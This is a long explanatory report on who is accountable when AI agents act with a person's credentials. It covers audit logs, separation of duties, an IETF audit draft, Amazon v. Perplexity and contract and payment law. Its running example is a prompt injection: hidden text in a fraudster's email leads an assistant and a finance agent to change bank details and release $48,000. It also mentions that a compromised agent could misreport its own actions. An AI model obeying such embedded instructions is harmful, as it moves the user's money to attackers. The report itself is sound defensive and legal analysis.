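Besides a record of who acted, auditors sometimes want non-repudiation, which means evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an action. AU-10 in SP 800-53 calls for "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed an action. Each organisation decides which actions need this evidence, and releasing a large payment would be an obvious choice.

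The words in brackets make AU-10 easier to satisfy and less useful for Dana. A company could comply by proving that either she or her agent made the payment, without showing which. Dana's company cannot prove even that, because a thief with a copy of her token would have left the same log entry. Stronger evidence could rule out a thief, but the company would still have to decide whether an agent following a fraudster's instructions was acting on Dana's behalf.

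One definition in NIST's glossary describes non-repudiation as protection against someone "falsely denying having performed a particular action". Dana would be telling the truth if she denied making the payment, so a system that made her denial impossible to believe would produce convincing evidence of something that did not happen.

The usual technical means is a digital signature. Dana would have a private key, a secret number that her software uses to compute a signature from the exact text of a payment order. Anyone with the matching public key could check that the signature fits the text. If somebody later changed the amount or the account number, the check would fail. The signature therefore proves that someone or something used Dana's key to sign this order. It doesn't prove that Dana did so if another person or program could use the key. If her assistant can sign for her, the signature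 has the same weakness as her name in the log.

Dana's company therefore needs a step that the agent cannot perform. SP 800-53 describes one under out-of-band authentication, which uses a second communication path to check a request. After receiving the payment order, the accounting system could send a confirmation request to Dana's phone. The request would have to show the amount and the account, since her answer to a bare "Approve?" would prove very little. The agent must also have no access to the second path. A confirmation code sent to Dana's mailbox would be useless, because the agent reads her mail.

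### One agent with two people's credentials

Many companies do not let the employee who prepares a payment also approve it, a control auditors call separation of duties. According to NIST, it reduces the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", meaning that a dishonest clerk would need an accomplice to steal money. AC-5 in NIST SP 800-53 requires an organisation to document which duties need separating and to set up its access permissions accordingly.

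Dana's company had no such rule, since her account could do everything. Suppose it introduces one after the fraud, so that Dana prepares payments and her manager, Priya, approves them. Both are busy, and both connect the same assistant to their accounts. Another fraudulent email arrives, and the log reads:

| Time | User | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05:31 | Dana | Prepare payment |
| 11:05:34 | Priya | Approve payment |

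The accounting system checks that the preparer's and approver's names differ, and they do. An auditor who samples this payment would also see two different names. But one program both prepared and approved the payment because of one fraudulent email, so the fraudster did not need to corrupt or deceive two people.

Reviewing each account separately does not reveal the problem, because Dana's account can only prepare payments and Priya's can only approve them. The auditor has to look at what the agent can do with all the credentials it holds. If P(x) is the set of operations that x can perform, then

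P(assistant) = P(Dana) ∪ P(Priya).

An agent that holds both a preparer's and an approver's credentials can do both jobs, so the duties are no longer separate. Limits in a delegation chain combine by intersection, but credentials that one agent holds side by side combine by union, so each extra credential can only add to what the agent can do. NIST warns that separation-of-duties violations can span several systems and advises organisations to consider all those systems together. For agents, this requires a list of whose credentials each agent can access.

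With delegated tokens, the accounting system could detect that the same agent was acting for both Dana and Priya, and refuse the approval. If the tokens name only the two people, the system has no basis for refusing. An auditor could still look for circumstantial signs, such as approvals that arrive within seconds of the order or come from the same server.

Giving Dana and Priya separate agents means that no single agent holds both people's permissions, but it may not restore a real check. If Priya's agent reads the same email, the same hidden text may deceive it too, especially if both agents use the same model. It might also approve whatever Dana's agent prepares. Approval is useful only if the approver might reach a different conclusion, so for large payments Priya should look at the order herself.

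NIST applies the same principle to audit logs, so the staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. An agent that helps a small IT team could easily hold credentials for both. It could then widen its own permissions and delete the record of the change. As an extra safeguard, SP 800-53 offers dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve the deletion of audit records. This fails if one agent can approve for both people.

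### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems are mainly those for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI in certain regulated products. Article 12 does not require every AI system's log to identify the person behind each action, though people often cite it as if it did.

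The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- monitoring the system after it goes on the market
- monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it

Article 12 does not explicitly require logs kept for these purposes to identify the user. For some systems they might have to in practice, if the organisation could not otherwise monitor the system properly.

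The third paragraph of Article 12 requires logs to identify people, but it covers only remote biometric identification systems. Such a system might compare faces in a crowd with a database of wanted people. Its logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database checked, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. Article 12 does not expressly require the log to name whoever started the search. The third paragraph also excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a face scan at login.

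Annex III does not list paying suppliers' invoices, so Article 12 would probably not apply to Dana's agents. It would apply if the company used a similar agent to screen job applicants. That agent could work through a recruiter's login and still comply, as long as its logs captured the relevant events.

The EU's "Digital Omnibus" amendments postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Once the duties apply, providers and users of high-risk systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A company that relied on OpenClaw's logs to comply would have a problem, because OpenClaw deletes day-old logs when it restarts.

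### A proposed architecture for agents' records

None of these rules explains how to connect what a person asked for with what an agent did. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to do this, even when agents from several companies are involved. The paper, dated 7 September, is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, which has not adopted it as a standard.

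In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three made the mistake, or whom to ask for a refund. Kühlewind and Birkholz note a similar problem with payments, which logs typically record without clearly linking them to anyone's intent or approval.

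They propose four types of record:

- An interaction record contains what a user and an agent exchange, including prompts, responses, approvals and refusals. It can also contain messages between agents.
- An action record describes an operation at the point where it takes effect, such as a payment in the accounting system.
- A delegation record describes who passed authority to whom, with what scope and under what constraints.
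- An authorization transition record describes a change in permissions, such as a new grant, an approval, a cancellation or an expiry.

A shared trace identifier links the records. The software creates one when Dana makes a request, and each program includes it in its own requests, either in a web header or inside a token. Each record contains the trace identifier and the identifier of its "parent", the event that led to it. An auditor can collect every record with the same trace identifier and follow the parents back from the payment to the prompt. This doesn't require a central system to monitor the whole process, but every program has to pass the identifier on.

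The architecture also separates the recorder from the agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's own records can be useful but cannot by themselves provide non-repudiation to an outsider. AU-9 in SP 800-53 already includes a similar option, storing audit records on a physically different system from the one under audit. However, the Kühlewind and Birkholz draft also lets a company run the recorder alongside the agent, or let each agent's operator keep its own store. These arrangements are easier to set up but require an auditor to trust the operator more.

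Two further mechanisms, both optional, make the records more trustworthy. The first, attestation, is signed evidence about the origin of a record. In its weakest form, a program signs its own statement. In its strongest form, attestation shows what software was running, and in what configuration, when the agent acted. An auditor could use this to check that the finance agent was the version the company had approved.

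The other mechanism is an append-only log. Anyone with permission can add entries, but nobody can remove them. The recorder submits a signed record, or just its hash, a short code computed from the content, and the log returns a receipt. If the company later altered the record, the hash would no longer match, and if it deleted the record, the receipt would show that something was missing. Neither mechanism ensures that a record is true, so if the recorder wrongly states that Dana approved a payment, the log will preserve that error.

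### Dana's payment in the draft's format

The draft includes sample records but describes its field names as placeholders. It has no sample interaction record, so the one below uses the fields common to the others and adds "content" for Dana's request:

```
{
  "event_id": "int-001",
  "trace_id": "trace-7f3",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-06T10:40:05Z",
  "type": "interaction",
  "actor": { "type": "user", "id": "dana" },
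  "content": "Summarise the unpaid invoices in my mailbox"
}
```

The assistant then reads the fraudster's email and sends the finance agent a message telling it to change the bank details and pay. That message is another interaction record, "int-002", whose parent is "int-001". The assistant also passes on its authority:

```
{
  "event_id": "del-001",
  "trace_id": "trace-7f3",
  "parent_id": "int-002",
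  "timestamp": "2026-10-06T10:42:10Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "assistant" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "finance-agent" },
  "scope": ["invoices.read", "suppliers.edit", "payments.release"],
  "constraints": {}
}
```

The empty "constraints" field shows that the assistant added no limits. The change of bank details and the payment each produce an action record. This is the one for the payment:

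```
{
  "event_id": "act-002",
  "trace_id": "trace-7f3",
  "parent_id": "int-002",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-06T10:42:19Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "finance-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "dana" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "accounting-system",
    "operation": "release_payment"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["dana", "assistant", "finance-agent"],
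  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["invoices.read", "suppliers.edit", "payments.release"]
  }
}
```

The last record dates from the day Dana connected the assistant, five weeks earlier:

```
{
  "event_id": "auth-001",
  "trace_id": "trace-19c",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-01T09:15:00Z",
  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "previous_state": { "scope": [] },
  "new_state": {
    "scope": ["invoices.read", "suppliers.edit", "payments.release"]
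  },
  "trigger": { "type": "user_approval" },
  "actor": { "type": "user", "id": "dana" }
}
```

An auditor who starts with the payment can follow its parent link to the assistant's message, and from there to Dana's request for a summary. That request didn't cover the payment, and no record shows that anyone approved it. OpenClaw's transcripts can label an agent's instructions as the user's. These records avoid that error because "int-002" names the assistant as the sender.

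Some important facts are still hard to find. In September, Dana gave the assistant permission to make payments, so the record of that decision has a different trace identifier. An auditor who looked only at "trace-7f3" would see a broad scope without learning who had granted it. The sample action record also has no field for the amount or the receiving account, which anyone auditing payments would want. The fraudster does not appear in any of these records. The assistant's reading of the mailbox would need its own action record, which under the draft would preferably contain a hash of the output rather than the full text. The hash could confirm that a copy of the email was genuine, but only if the company had saved one.

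The accounting system also needs a way to fill in the "actor" field. In the original story, the finance agent used a token that named only Dana, so a record based on that token would have listed Dana as the actor. The architecture therefore depends on the company adopting delegated tokens first.

The draft is inconsistent about who writes the action records. In one passage the agent writes them, while in another, services record each request as they observed it. The second is much better evidence, because a compromised agent could lie about its own actions. The draft also makes the user the "sub" of any token issued for a task, but its sample token puts the agent there. If the company followed the sample and its accounting system logged only "sub", the log would name the agent and omit Dana.

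### What the draft leaves unsolved

Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems that the architecture does not solve:

- A hostile service may refuse to record what happened when an agent used it.
- The operators of all the different parts may collude.
- The model behind the agent may not be aligned, meaning that it may not do what people want.

Dana's employer runs the assistant, the finance agent, the accounting system and probably the recorder too, so a senior manager who wanted to blame Dana for a payment would not need to collude with anyone at another company. An append-only log held outside the company would make it hard to change the records afterwards, though the manager could still have false ones created at the time.

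The third problem is closest to what happened to Dana. The finance agent and the assistant did the wrong thing, and better records would only have described it more accurately. Kühlewind and Birkholz design the architecture for use after the event and treat real-time enforcement as out of scope.

### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

In May 2026, Kühlewind and Birkholz also proposed an IETF working group to turn these ideas into standards. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a "birds of a feather" session, where IETF participants discuss whether to start new work. The group would write an architecture, record formats, extensions to existing protocols and deployment advice. Its charter excluded auditing policies and compliance frameworks, so auditors would decide how much of the standardised evidence to require.

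The charter drew some early criticism. Thomas Fossati, quoted in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, saw considerable overlap with existing IETF groups, including those responsible for OAuth and for the identities of running programs. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer building a product for delegating credentials, thought the scope was too narrow. Sweeney said that consumers' agents often use shopping sites that offer no OAuth login and accept only a session cookie, and asked that the charter also cover cookies and API keys. Sweeney has a commercial interest in this change, but the objection is fair, because an agent working through Dana's open browser session would otherwise fall outside the system.

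The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July. The request's document history records no reason, but the overlap Fossati commented on is a plausible one.

Work on the idea continued after the refusal. Kühlewind and Birkholz published the revised architecture in September, and an AUDIT session took place at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, mentions the session but reports no decision to form a working group. At the same meeting, the OAuth and program-identity groups held a joint session on whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The name "finance-agent" could refer to either in Dana's audit records, as it could in her token.

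## Whose act it is in law

Even complete records would show only that the finance agent released the $48,000. A court would still have to attribute the payment to a person or company, because a program cannot own money, owe a debt or defend a lawsuit. The candidates are Dana, her employer, the company that supplied the agent and the fraudster. Courts usually settle this before considering liability, although a company can be liable for its own carelessness or for a defective product regardless of whose act the payment was.

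The act is not legally the AI agent's, because only a person can be a legal agent. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quotes the Restatement of Agency's requirement that a person have the "legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations", and its comment that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". In agency law, Dana's assistant therefore has the same status as her spreadsheet, even though the assistant chose its own steps.

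Calling a program an instrument does not settle whose instrument it is. Dana connected the assistant, her employer allowed it, its supplier runs the model, and the fraudster gave the assistant the instructions it followed. In 2026, a US appeals court faced a simpler version of this question in a dispute about shopping.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks for a toaster, the Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser carries them out in the user's account. Only the browser communicates with Amazon, as EFF explained to the court in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed on behalf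 of several digital-rights and technology groups.

These requests look to Amazon like the customer's own. Comet could have sent a "user-agent string" showing that an agent was active, which would also have let Amazon block the Assistant, but Perplexity chose not to include one. In the terms used earlier, Comet impersonates its users with their permission.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA is a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

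### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the Assistant off Amazon until the case was decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The cost of the hours Amazon's staff spent building tools to detect and block Comet easily exceeded the $5,000 threshold.

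The order relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a user's contacts from several social networks. In a promotion that rewarded users for inviting others, it caused messages to be sent to their Facebook friends. Facebook told it to stop, but it continued. The court held that Power Ventures needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before.

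McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, criticizes Judge Chesney's short written order for not addressing whether an agent is more like a browser or like a human assistant using delegated credentials. McCarthy also thinks *Power Ventures* was a poor match, because Power Ventures used people's accounts to build and promote its own competing service, whereas Comet's users were just shopping.

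The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it while Perplexity appealed, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

### "A tool, not a person"

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the case could be seen as the user giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Tung added that much depended on choosing the right analogy, according to a news report on Stockopedia.

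The court chose a different one. On 4 August, Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for all three judges that Amazon was unlikely to win, and they cancelled the injunction. The reasoning has five steps:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person, which includes a company.
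2. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it cannot be the one who accessed Amazon.
3. To access a computer is to enter the system itself or a part of it, such as a folder or database. This definition comes from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision.
4. Perplexity received screenshots and may have sent instructions, but its servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. Those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entering Amazon's system.
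5. The user therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

Since Perplexity had probably not accessed anything, the court did not need to decide whether it had authorisation. The California claim failed for the same reason. California law defines access more broadly and also covers causing access, but the judges thought the user was still the one doing so.

Judge Smith supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, its users might be guilty of conspiring with or helping it. The judges doubted that Congress meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser.

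The second step is the one people quote, but it does not settle whether Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers. A burglar who sends a robot through a window has entered the house, even though the robot is a tool and not a person. Judge Smith accepts this by going on to ask whether Perplexity used the Assistant to gain access. The reason for answering no must therefore come from the fourth step.

Dana's case shows why the fourth step is not enough on its own. The fraudster's computer never communicated with the accounting system either, because the fraudster only sent an email and the company's own agents did the rest. If access required a direct connection, the fraudster would not have accessed the system, and the intruder would seem to be Dana or her employer. The important difference is that Comet's users had asked for the shopping, whereas Dana had asked only for a summary. A court could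 reach a sensible result in both cases by considering what the user requested as well as which computers communicated.

### How the court distinguished *Power Ventures*

The Ninth Circuit did not overrule *Power Ventures*. Judge Smith wrote that the 2016 judges had assumed "without discussion" that Power Ventures accessed Facebook, and had mostly analysed authorisation. A case is weak precedent on a point its judges assumed. On this view, the rule that a company needs the website's permission as well as the user's still applies, but only once the website has shown that the company accessed the website's computers.

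The court refers to "several" differences between the two cases but clearly explains only this one. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* describes another, which is that Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. This fits the court's emphasis on Comet's design, but the opinion does not describe Power Ventures' network connections in any detail.

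Perplexity's preferred precedent was *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a trial court found that a browser extension did not violate the CFAA by collecting data Facebook had already sent to users. Judge Smith thought this was not a perfect match either, because the Assistant does more than passively collect data.

### What the court left open

The judges limited their ruling to "access" under the two computer-crime laws, and to the Assistant as described in the evidence so far. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) for the Assistant's actions, or whether a company might control its agent so closely that the company itself enters the website. Because this was an appeal over a preliminary injunction, they decided only who was likely to win.

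In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, but those terms bind Amazon's customers, not Perplexity. *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that if anyone is violating Amazon's conditions, it is the customers. Amazon apparently suspended some accounts at first and then reversed course. The reversal is understandable, since suspensions punish Amazon's own customers when its dispute is with Perplexity.

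The ruling may also leave users more exposed to legal claims. In a comment at the end of *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring its computer-access claims against users. The judges rejected Amazon's theory partly to protect users from criminal liability, but under their own theory the user is the one who accessed Amazon. A user with a valid account would have a strong defence, because Amazon had authorised that account. But the Supreme Court has not decided whether a contract or policy can limit authorisation under the CFAA, or whether only a technical barrier can.

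On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the judges should have deferred to Judge Chesney's findings of fact and had failed to apply an earlier decision of the court, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Everything-PR's *Amazon v. Perplexity Ninth Circuit Oral Arguments June 11 2026* says the refusal covered rehearing by a larger panel and that the case has gone back to the trial court.

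### The case for Amazon

Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions belong to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers decide what it does. A browser such as Safari can fill in a customer's address, but it does not choose which product to buy. Perplexity had itself said the Assistant behaves "like an efficient human shopper". If Perplexity had employed people to log in and shop for customers, it would be hard to deny that Perplexity was accessing Amazon, and Amazon saw no reason to treat software differently.

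The argument that Perplexity itself accessed Amazon seems stronger than the ruling suggests. A user who asks for "a good toaster under $100" makes one decision, and Perplexity's system makes dozens, including which pages to open and which product to buy. In ordinary speech, both are shopping. The CFAA does not say that only one person can access a computer at a time, so finding that the user accessed Amazon does not by itself rule out that Perplexity did too.

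Websites also have good reasons to want to know when software is using an account. McCarthy, who strongly criticises Amazon's legal theory, lists account security and fraud prevention among them, and Dana's employer would want to know for the same reasons. But Amazon's evidence of harm was thin. Its expert had not managed to reproduce all the security problems researchers had reported, according to Perplexity. Only one risk in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Amazon also has a commercial motive, because an agent does not look at advertisements.

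Goldman asks why the law should not support Amazon's clearly expressed wish to keep agents out, but notes that website owners tend to claim more control than they need. The disagreement is over who should decide which software a customer may use. If a website owner can revoke an agent's permission by letter, making further access a federal crime, the owner decides. The Ninth Circuit's ruling leaves the decision to the customer unless the owner is willing to enforce the website's terms against that customer.

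### Kerr's agency test

In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in computer crime, argues that when an account holder shares a password, the recipient's access is authorised only while they act as the account holder's agent.

Kerr borrows the rule from physical trespass. In one case, a man gave an employee his house key so the employee could feed his pets while he was away. The employee later used the key to enter for another reason, and the court held that this was trespass. Kerr once gave an assistant the password to a Gmail account so she could collect students' work from it, and writes that "legally speaking, she was me". By contrast, Brian Rich bought a company's login to LendingTree, a financial-services business, from one of the company's employees. He used it for his own profit, so on Kerr's test his access was no more authorized than that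 of a thief who had guessed the password.

The test gives an account holder less power to grant access than it gives a website owner. Amazon can give a customer full use of an account, but the customer can authorize others to use it only on her behalf. Otherwise one customer could let in any number of strangers, and Amazon would lose control over whom it admits.

Kerr would also disregard terms of use that forbid sharing a password. A website can respond to a violation by suspending the account, and anyone who knowingly keeps using a suspended account is trespassing. Until the website suspends the account, the customer and her agent remain authorised.

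The test would probably favour Perplexity if applied to Comet, but for a different reason from the Ninth Circuit's. A court could accept that Perplexity accessed Amazon and still find the access authorised, because Perplexity was acting for the customer. Perplexity would have to be the legal agent, since the Assistant is not a person. This reasoning is more convincing than holding that Perplexity did not access Amazon even though its servers chose where to click, but it conflicts with *Power Ventures*, under which the user's permission is not enough once the website has objected.

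Kerr (2026) raised another difficulty in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a post for the magazine Reason published in June, shortly after the hearing. Earlier cases treated a password as a gate to a private area, such as a person's messages or a police database. Many shops now ask for a login mainly to keep track of customers, and Kerr asks whether such a login is a gate. If it isn't, the CFAA might not protect what lies behind it. Dana's accounting system is an easier case, because its login clearly protects private records.

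Courts elsewhere may not follow the Ninth Circuit. The Cato Institute's *Power Ventures v. Facebook* describes a split among the US appeals courts over how to decide what counts as authorised access. Two draw on agency law, two on contract law and three, including the Ninth Circuit, on property law. Kerr's test might be easier to argue in a court that already uses agency law.

### Changing the facts

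Suppose first that the agent runs on its vendor's servers and logs in with the customer's stored password. This is already common. Wu points out that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses its own virtual computer. The customer requests and gets the same toaster, but the vendor's machine connects directly to Amazon, so the fourth step of the court's reasoning no longer holds. Once Amazon told the vendor to stop, any further access might be illegal under *Power Ventures*. Cooley warns developers that such designs carry greater risk.

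Under Kerr's test, moving the software to another machine would change nothing, because the vendor would still be acting for the customer. Wu agrees, and proposes that courts presume a vendor has its user's authorisation whenever its agent is carrying out the user's task. The website could rebut that presumption by showing that the vendor had used the access for its own purposes. Wu makes the strong objection that the Ninth Circuit's approach can make a federal crime depend on which machine the software runs on, which the customer has no way to see.

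If a vendor used a customer's session to copy her order history for its own advertising business, both Kerr and Wu would call the access unauthorised, because it no longer served her. A mistake is harder to classify. An agent that buys two toasters when the customer wanted one has exceeded its instructions, but not for anyone else's benefit, so Wu's exception would not apply. Kerr's test might put the second purchase outside the agency, but the CFAA also requires the access to be intentional. Kerr takes this to mean that the defendant must have known of, or hoped for, the facts that made it unauthorised. At the June hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. If it does not, a court has to look at what the vendor or the user knew, and they will usually have known nothing about an honest mistake.

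An agent that follows a prompt injection also exceeds the user's instructions, but here a person intended the result. The fraudster knew that neither Dana nor her employer had agreed to the payment. On Kerr's reasoning, the finance agent was acting for the fraudster when it used Dana's credential, so the fraudster is in the position of someone who stole her password. Dana did not intend to misuse the system, and neither, as far as the records show, did the agents' suppliers.

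Finally, suppose Dana withdraws consent by disconnecting the assistant on Monday, but a copy on the vendor's servers still has a working token and opens her invoices on Tuesday. The vendor is no longer acting for her, so under Kerr's test it has lost its authorisation, even though the token still works. Kerr cites a case in which an administrator resigned from a company and kept using a hidden account that it had neglected to close. The court held that the working password did not mean the company still wanted him there. The administrator knew his access had ended, but the vendor may not have known if Dana's cancellation never reached the program on its servers. In that case, the Tuesday access would be unauthorised but perhaps not intentional, and the records of when she cancelled and when the vendor received the message would matter a great deal.

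### Contracts made by software

The CFAA concerns who accessed a computer, but businesses more often need to know who made an agreement. Legislators answered much of that question before language models existed.

The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. This covers both of Dana's agents. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. In their official comments, the drafters call it a tool of the person who uses it, the same word the Ninth Circuit chose 27 years later. They also anticipated that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

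Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works. Dana's valid token would therefore count as evidence that a message sent from her account was hers. But the section creates no presumption that the account holder acted, so Dana could rebut that evidence with the fraudster's email and her own prompt. Even if the message is attributed to her or her employer, its legal effect under section 9 depends on the context and on any agreement between the parties.

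Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did, and so can an electronic agent and a human. A company therefore cannot escape a deal merely by pointing out that nobody there read it. The section leaves the terms of the contract, and defences such as fraud and mistake, to ordinary contract law.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is narrower. It prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party the contract would bind. Another rule has to determine whether the action is attributable to that party.

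In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact in whole or in part. Between the parties to a contract, it attributes an automated system's action according to whatever procedure they have agreed on. If they have agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An action is still attributed this way even if it was unexpected. But the other party cannot rely on the action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

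The garden-centre agent's order for 4,000 bags of compost can form a contract under section 14, although no human at the company saw it. If the supplier has no reason to suspect an error, the company owes the price. But if the company has ordered 400 bags every month for years, the supplier might reasonably be expected to notice the extra zero. Under the UNCITRAL rule, the supplier could then lose the right to rely on the order, and American courts can reach a similar result through the doctrine of mistake. If the operations director learns of the mistake and sells the extra compost anyway, the company has probably ratified the order, meaning it has accepted the act as its own after the fact.

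### Actual and apparent authority

With a human agent, the legal question is whether the agent had authority. An agent has actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated to them through words or conduct, that the principal wants them to act as they do. Under the Restatement, this includes acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Dana has actual authority to pay real suppliers, which would cover opening their invoices even if nobody had mentioned it.

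Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief comes from the principal's own words or conduct. If Dana's employer secretly forbade her to place orders above $10,000, a supplier who had always dealt with her could still enforce a $12,000 order. The employer gave her the job title, email address and history of dealings that made the order look normal.

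A token's scope does not establish either kind of authority. The finance agent's token allowed a payment of $48,000, but nobody had told the agent, in words or by implication, that the company wanted to pay a stranger. Outsiders do not usually see the token, so it can hardly have led them to believe that the agent had authority.

A program is not a person, so it cannot hold authority in the strict sense. A court can usually reach the same result as if it could, by treating the agent's message as the employer's own, or as Dana's, and asking whether the recipient reasonably relied on it. A company that puts an agent in charge of ordering and honours its orders for a year would struggle to argue against a supplier that the agent had no power to place them.

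### Is Dana's employer bound by the changed bank details?

The employer probably still owes the real supplier. A court could well attribute the finance agent's edit to the employer, because the agent changed a record in the employer's own accounting system using tools the employer had chosen. But the edit was not an agreement with anybody. The supplier never asked for payment to a new account and did not know about the change. Its contract still entitles it to its money, and paying a stranger does not normally cancel a debt.

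The fraudster could not enforce the change either. Apparent authority requires a reasonable belief, and the fraudster knew that the instructions were false. The result is the same under the UNCITRAL rule, because the employer could not reasonably have expected the change and the fraudster knew it. Fraud would defeat any supposed agreement anyway.

The employer would be in a weaker position if an honest outsider had relied on false details. Suppose the hidden text had told the assistant to email the company's customers new account details for their payments. The messages would come from Dana's real address, and dealing with accounts is her job. A customer who paid the fraudster could argue that the employer had made the message look genuine by giving Dana that role and connecting an agent to her mailbox. If a court agreed, the payment would settle the customer's debt to the employer. The employer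 would reply that a sensible customer telephones before sending a large sum to a new account, and the result might depend on how unusual the message looked.

Whether the employer authorised the $48,000 transfer is a separate question between the employer and its bank. UETA generally doesn't govern bank transfers, which fall under payment rules with their own tests for when a customer has authorised an order.

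## Who bears the loss

Dana's employer has paid $48,000 to a fraudster and still owes the real supplier. The employer bears the loss unless it can make someone else pay. This table lists the parties it might claim against and how a record that names only Dana affects each claim.

| Possible payer | Main legal basis | What the claimant must prove | Effect of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Negligence, or breach of her duties as an employee | She was careless and this caused the loss | Hurts her, because she appears to have made the payment |
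| Her employer | Payment law; its own or Dana's negligence | The bank must prove it followed the agreed checks; anyone else must prove carelessness that harmed them | Hurts the employer, because it ties the act to someone doing her job there |
| The company that built the agent | Contract, negligence or product liability | A broken promise, carelessness or a defect, and that the agent caused the loss | Helps the company, because the record doesn't show that its agent took part |
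| The model's developer | Negligence or product liability, often with no contract | The model was at fault, and not only the software around it | Helps the developer for the same reason |
| The service that accepted the credential | Contract, negligence or payment law | It broke a promise or skipped a check | Helps the service, because the credential was valid |
| The attacker | Fraud, or recovery of the money | Who they are and that they took the money | Makes little difference if the money can be traced |

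### The employer against its bank

Transfers between US business bank accounts mostly fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), model legislation that the states have enacted. Its drafters faced a problem much like the one agents now cause. A bank receives a payment order as a message on a screen and has "no way of determining the identity or the authority" of whoever caused it to be sent, according to the official comments reprinted in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995). The drafters therefore made who bears the loss depend mainly on whether the bank carried out the security checks it had agreed with the customer.

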